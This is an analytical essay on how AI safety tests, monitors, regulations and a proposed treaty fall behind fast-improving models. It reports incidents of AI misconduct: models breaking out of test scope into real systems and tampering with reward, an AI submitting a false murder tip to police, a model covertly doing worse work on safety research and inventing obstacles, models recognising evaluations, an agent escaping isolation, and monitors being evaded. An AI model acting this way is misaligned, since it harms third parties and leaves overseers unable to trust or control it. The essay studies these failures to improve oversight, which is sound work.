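| OpenAI alerting staff to suspicious behaviour | Target of 30 minutes |
| Google DeepMind's releases, autumn 2026 | Four models in seven weeks |
| Doubling of the length of task that models can do | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months |
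| Staff turnover at four AI companies | 20 to 36 per cent of new employees leave within two years |
| US elections | Two years for Congress, four for the presidency |
| The EU's AI Act | Over three years from proposal to law |
| Reform of nuclear safeguards after the Gulf War | Six years |

A rule that rarely changes can still be a good one. Legislators do not have to amend a law against fraud for each new model, because the law does not depend on what models can do. Problems arise when rules or tests that rarely change rely on facts about particular models, as when a test is built around the last model's mistakes or a statute includes a number based on current models.

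### What goes out of date

Safety tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This was sensible, but tests built this way will always be best at finding the previous model's failures.

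Test procedures can also become unsafe as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests as standard. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed its practice.

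Anthropic's checks on training also fell behind. Companies train models partly by having them practise on large numbers of tasks, called environments, and rewarding success. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge each one that its software flagged. In April, it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

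Those dismissals matter because faulty training environments can teach a model to behave badly. Anthropic trained a model on 80 training environments it knew were faulty. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

Experts' knowledge also becomes less useful for oversight as models improve, even if the experts forget nothing. The World Economic Forum article on the "oversight paradox" cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent. The best model scored 39 per cent in late 2023 and about 94 per cent in 2026. The comparison is imperfect, but a scientist who could easily correct the 2023 model's answers may struggle to improve on the 2026 model's.

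Numerical thresholds in laws have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that number, but somebody has to notice when smaller models have become as capable as those above the threshold.

Companies can change their own thresholds much more easily, perhaps too easily. OpenAI's policy was to halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes this commitment as voluntary. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026),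 the company also admitted that its rulebook was outdated and began rewriting it. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of this type of training in the meantime, which counts in its favour. But a company that rewrites a limit just as a model approaches it resembles the NASA managers who renewed their own waivers, so outsiders should compare the old text with the new.

### A false tip about a murder

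Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a tip, posing as someone who might know about a case. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

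CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event, and a company releasing models at Google's autumn pace could release six or seven in that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the delay.

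An earlier and more serious incident, a break-in in January, took even longer to find. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August, while assembling records to share with METR, and found the January break-in, the fourth case.

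Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at a minute each would have taken one person about 85 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

These delays seem to have come from gaps in monitoring, not from tired reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample can easily miss a one-off event. Much of the monitoring Anthropic added that summer was for unreleased or frontier models, whereas Haiku 4.5 was a small model released the previous October. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had similarly concentrated on the declared sites.

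Anthropic published the case itself and considers the false tip much less severe than the break-ins, which seems right. Still, the tip didn't reach detectives because the police's spam filter blocked it.

### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's staff noticed a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during safety research. The company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a test on matched coding tasks in which Astra completed about 10 per cent of graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was framed as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

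The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But Astra did worse work without telling anyone, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

They probably missed it because a failure from low effort looks the same as a failure from lack of ability. Astra failed most items under either description, so a single failure doesn't show which kind it was. Detecting the difference requires comparing many tasks. A test needs about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

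The gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A company that had tested Sol, found nothing and assumed its successor was the same would have been wrong. Companies increasingly use models to help develop safeguards, so this kind of failure could also weaken later ones.

### When a model expects a test

Evaluations also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

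Suppose that two generations of a model both misbehave in 4 per cent of cases when they believe a situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. The first suspects half of its tests, so it misbehaves in 2 per cent of them. The second suspects 96 per cent of its tests, so it misbehaves in 0.16 per cent. Its developer would see a twelvefold improvement, even though both models behave equally badly in real use. A real model may behave the same way even when it suspects a test. But unless the developer knows how much suspicion changes behaviour, it cannot tell from the scores whether the new model is safer.

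Believing a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic thinks that when the models came across evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. OpenAI replays records from its coding agent, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. Anthropic reruns incidents with small changes to the surroundings and examines the model's internal state. Neither method can replace watching models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

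### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act cover how people oversee a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, over its lifetime.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, usually the developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a hospital or employer | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; suspend its use if it presents a serious risk; keep logs for at least six months |
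| 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that it still complies |

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Technical standards were late, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If METR's trend continued through the 16-month delay for most high-risk uses, models could do tasks about 22 times as long by the end of it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

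None of the three articles sets a minimum amount of practice for overseers, requires anyone to test whether they can still find errors, or specifies when to repeat such a test. Article 72 comes closest because it covers the system's whole lifetime, but it concerns the AI's performance. A hospital could have excellent data on its diagnostic software and still not know whether its radiologists could work without it. The World Economic Forum article similarly criticizes Article 14 for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability.

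Regulators could reasonably interpret Article 26 of the Act as already covering this, because an overseer who has lost the skill no longer has the necessary competence. Adopting that interpretation in guidance would be much faster than amending the law. Regulators would still need to require unaided tests, because otherwise neither they nor the hospital would know when an overseer had lost the skill.

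The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Anthropic discovered its January break-in about seven months later, by which time a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the evidence.

### Who is still there

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, according to the World Economic Forum article. Those organisations also have trouble keeping staff. SignalFire's figures imply that about 18 per cent of new employees leave OpenAI each year and about 11 per cent leave Anthropic. At those rates, half of the people hired at the same time would have left after about three and a half years at OpenAI and six at Anthropic.

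Safety teams can lose people much faster. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that August that about 30 people had worked on the safety of such systems and about 16 remained. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports. One resignation is weak evidence of a company's overall turnover, but losing the person in charge of safety reports may make the next report harder to compare with the last.

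In government, changes of purpose are easier to document than staff losses. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, 15 months after its founding. The first director of its American counterpart left the same month, after about a year, and by June the government had renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes were open political decisions rather than cultural drift, but they meant that some researchers' mission was different from the one they had joined to work on less than two years earlier.

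Turnover also spreads knowledge, because people who leave a company may join an evaluator or a regulator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that brings in assessors from four outside organisations, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors gain some knowledge of OpenAI's systems, although they will move on too. Companies could make departures less damaging by recording, for each check, the incident that prompted it and what would justify removing it.

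### Monitors that keep pace

Only automated monitors can read everything a fast-moving agent does, but a quick alert does not guarantee a quick response. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

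OpenAI's 35-second halt is counted from the decision to stop, so it would have shortened only the last step. The Next Web describes a better arrangement, in which a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes. By that standard, the alert on 20 September was timely, but the run stopped about two hours late. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. In a job that size, a two-hour delay would allow another 20,000 agent-hours of work.

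Stopping by default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, where NASA repeatedly failed to put it. Staff could still get used to clearing alerts without reading them, so the company would need to plant some realistic fake ones. It would also have to keep paying for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A future manager could be tempted to cut this spending after several quiet years.

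METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports on three weeks of testing by two outside researchers, who found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which models can pick up bad habits. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such training of its most capable models.

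A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an old result from software engineering to this problem:

*share of work with an undetected flaw* = (*flaw rate* × *miss rate*) + *covariance*.

The covariance is positive when a checker tends to miss the same flaws that the model tends to produce. Suppose a model writes flawed code in 10 per cent of tasks and its checker misses 10 per cent of flaws planted by someone else. If the model's flaws and the checker's misses were independent, 1 per cent of tasks would result in code with an undetected flaw. If the checker misses 40 per cent of the model's own flaws, the figure is 4 per cent. Ghanem proposes using the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 4, to measure how far a pair of systems fail together.

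Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this across models that build, defend and attack the same software. Other researchers cited in the paper have found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve, so a checker that was reasonably independent two generations ago may not be now. Using a different company's model helps only partly, because many models learn from the same public data. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs fail in different ways from AI models, but they cover only some kinds of flaw. Shared errors are also a concern in Anthropic's search for break-ins, in which Claude reviewed the records of other Claude models.

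### Retesting when something changes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

A company should set an expiry date for its safety case, like the one for guards at nuclear waste sites, and also retest the case whenever the model, its permissions or the people overseeing it change.

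| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | Whether reviewers and monitors catch its errors, and whether it works equally hard on matched tasks |
| The agent's tools or permissions | Whether its limits hold and people can stop it in time |
| The automated checker | Which of the model's own errors it misses |
| A large part of the review team | What the remaining reviewers catch without the checker |
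| Nothing, for six months | A sample of all of these |

The obvious objection is that testing every model takes too much reviewer time. A test with 400 errors and 400 harmless items takes one reviewer about 67 hours at five minutes an item. Testing four models in seven weeks would take each reviewer 267 hours, which is almost a full-time job. A company would therefore need a shorter test for most releases, with the full one reserved for large changes or worrying results. A test with 50 errors would reveal only a large fall in detection, but it would be better than assuming that last month's result still holds. A company without enough reviewer time for even the shorter test is releasing models faster than it can oversee them.

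### Giving people more time

Companies can also slow the development of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

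The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the delay would slow the field's progress to dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments and its competitors do not stop.

The 14-day wait could still be useful for oversight because it gives staff two weeks to study a model before the model helps build its successor. But it helps only with problems that staff can find in that time. OpenAI's monitor caught the September agent within minutes, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, so a two-week wait would not have been long enough to catch it.

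Pauses seem to achieve more when people have a specific repair to make. During its month-long freeze in April, Anthropic rebuilt its system for reviewing training environments. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, investigated the agent's route to the internet, and added two independent layers of safeguards. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Waiting periods could work the same way. Anthropic could keep the 14 days as a minimum and extend the wait until reviewers and monitors had passed a test on the new model.

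A company that waits for a test result may fall behind one that does not, which would put pressure on whoever grades the test. Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development.

### A treaty meant to last for decades

The most detailed plan for doing that internationally comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips, and owners would have to register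 any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The halt would last until people could develop such AI safely, which might take decades. Over 20 years, the agreement would have to survive five American presidential elections. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years and one change of president.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if everyone obeyed them. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If it halves every *h* years, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ must fall after *t* years to

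10²⁴ × (½)^(*t*/*h*)

to hold capabilities at the same level. Radioactive waste becomes safer on a similar curve, but here the curve shows how quickly a fixed limit stops protecting anyone.

| Years after the start | Limit needed if requirements halve every 8 months | Limit needed if they halve every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9.9 × 10²² |
| 20 | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |

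The 20-year figure in the middle column is unrealistically small, since progress would surely slow before then. But at the eight-month rate, the necessary limit would fall within four and a half years to 10²² operations, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could perform that many operations in about 18 days, and their owner would not have to register them.

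MIRI's team anticipated this, so the draft restricts research as well as computing power and lets the coalition's technical body revise the limits. If the research ban stretched the halving time to three years, it would take about 20 years to reach the same point. The treaty's lifespan therefore depends mainly on how well it can suppress research. Verifying a research ban is much harder than verifying the location of chips, because an algorithm can fit in a notebook and existing AI models could help a small group find one. The draft acknowledges that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Even an agreement that lasted five years would provide far more time than Anthropic's delay, though it would need a plan for what follows.

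Reviewing the limits would also become harder politically, because each reduction would restrict something companies were already doing legally, and governments would be tempted to postpone it. The limits could instead fall automatically on a published schedule unless members voted to keep them where they were. That might eventually restrict fairly ordinary computing, but members would then have to decide openly whether to accept the risk.

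Funding would need a similar rule. As smaller clusters became dangerous and the limits fell, inspectors would have more places to check, so the flat budgets that have constrained nuclear inspectors would cause problems sooner for AI inspectors. Members could tie their contributions to the number of chips in their countries, so that the inspectorate's income rose with at least part of its workload.

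Staffing may be the hardest problem, because the treaty would ban much of the work that teaches inspectors their trade. The first generation could come from AI companies and would know how people train advanced models and where they might hide the work. Their successors, 20 years later, would have grown up under the ban, without that experience. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators, though they could at least practise by running the plant by hand. An inspectorate could run its own small, closely guarded research programme and test its inspectors by trying to hide forbidden training from them. Governments would then have to trust the inspectorate with the knowledge the treaty was meant to restrict.
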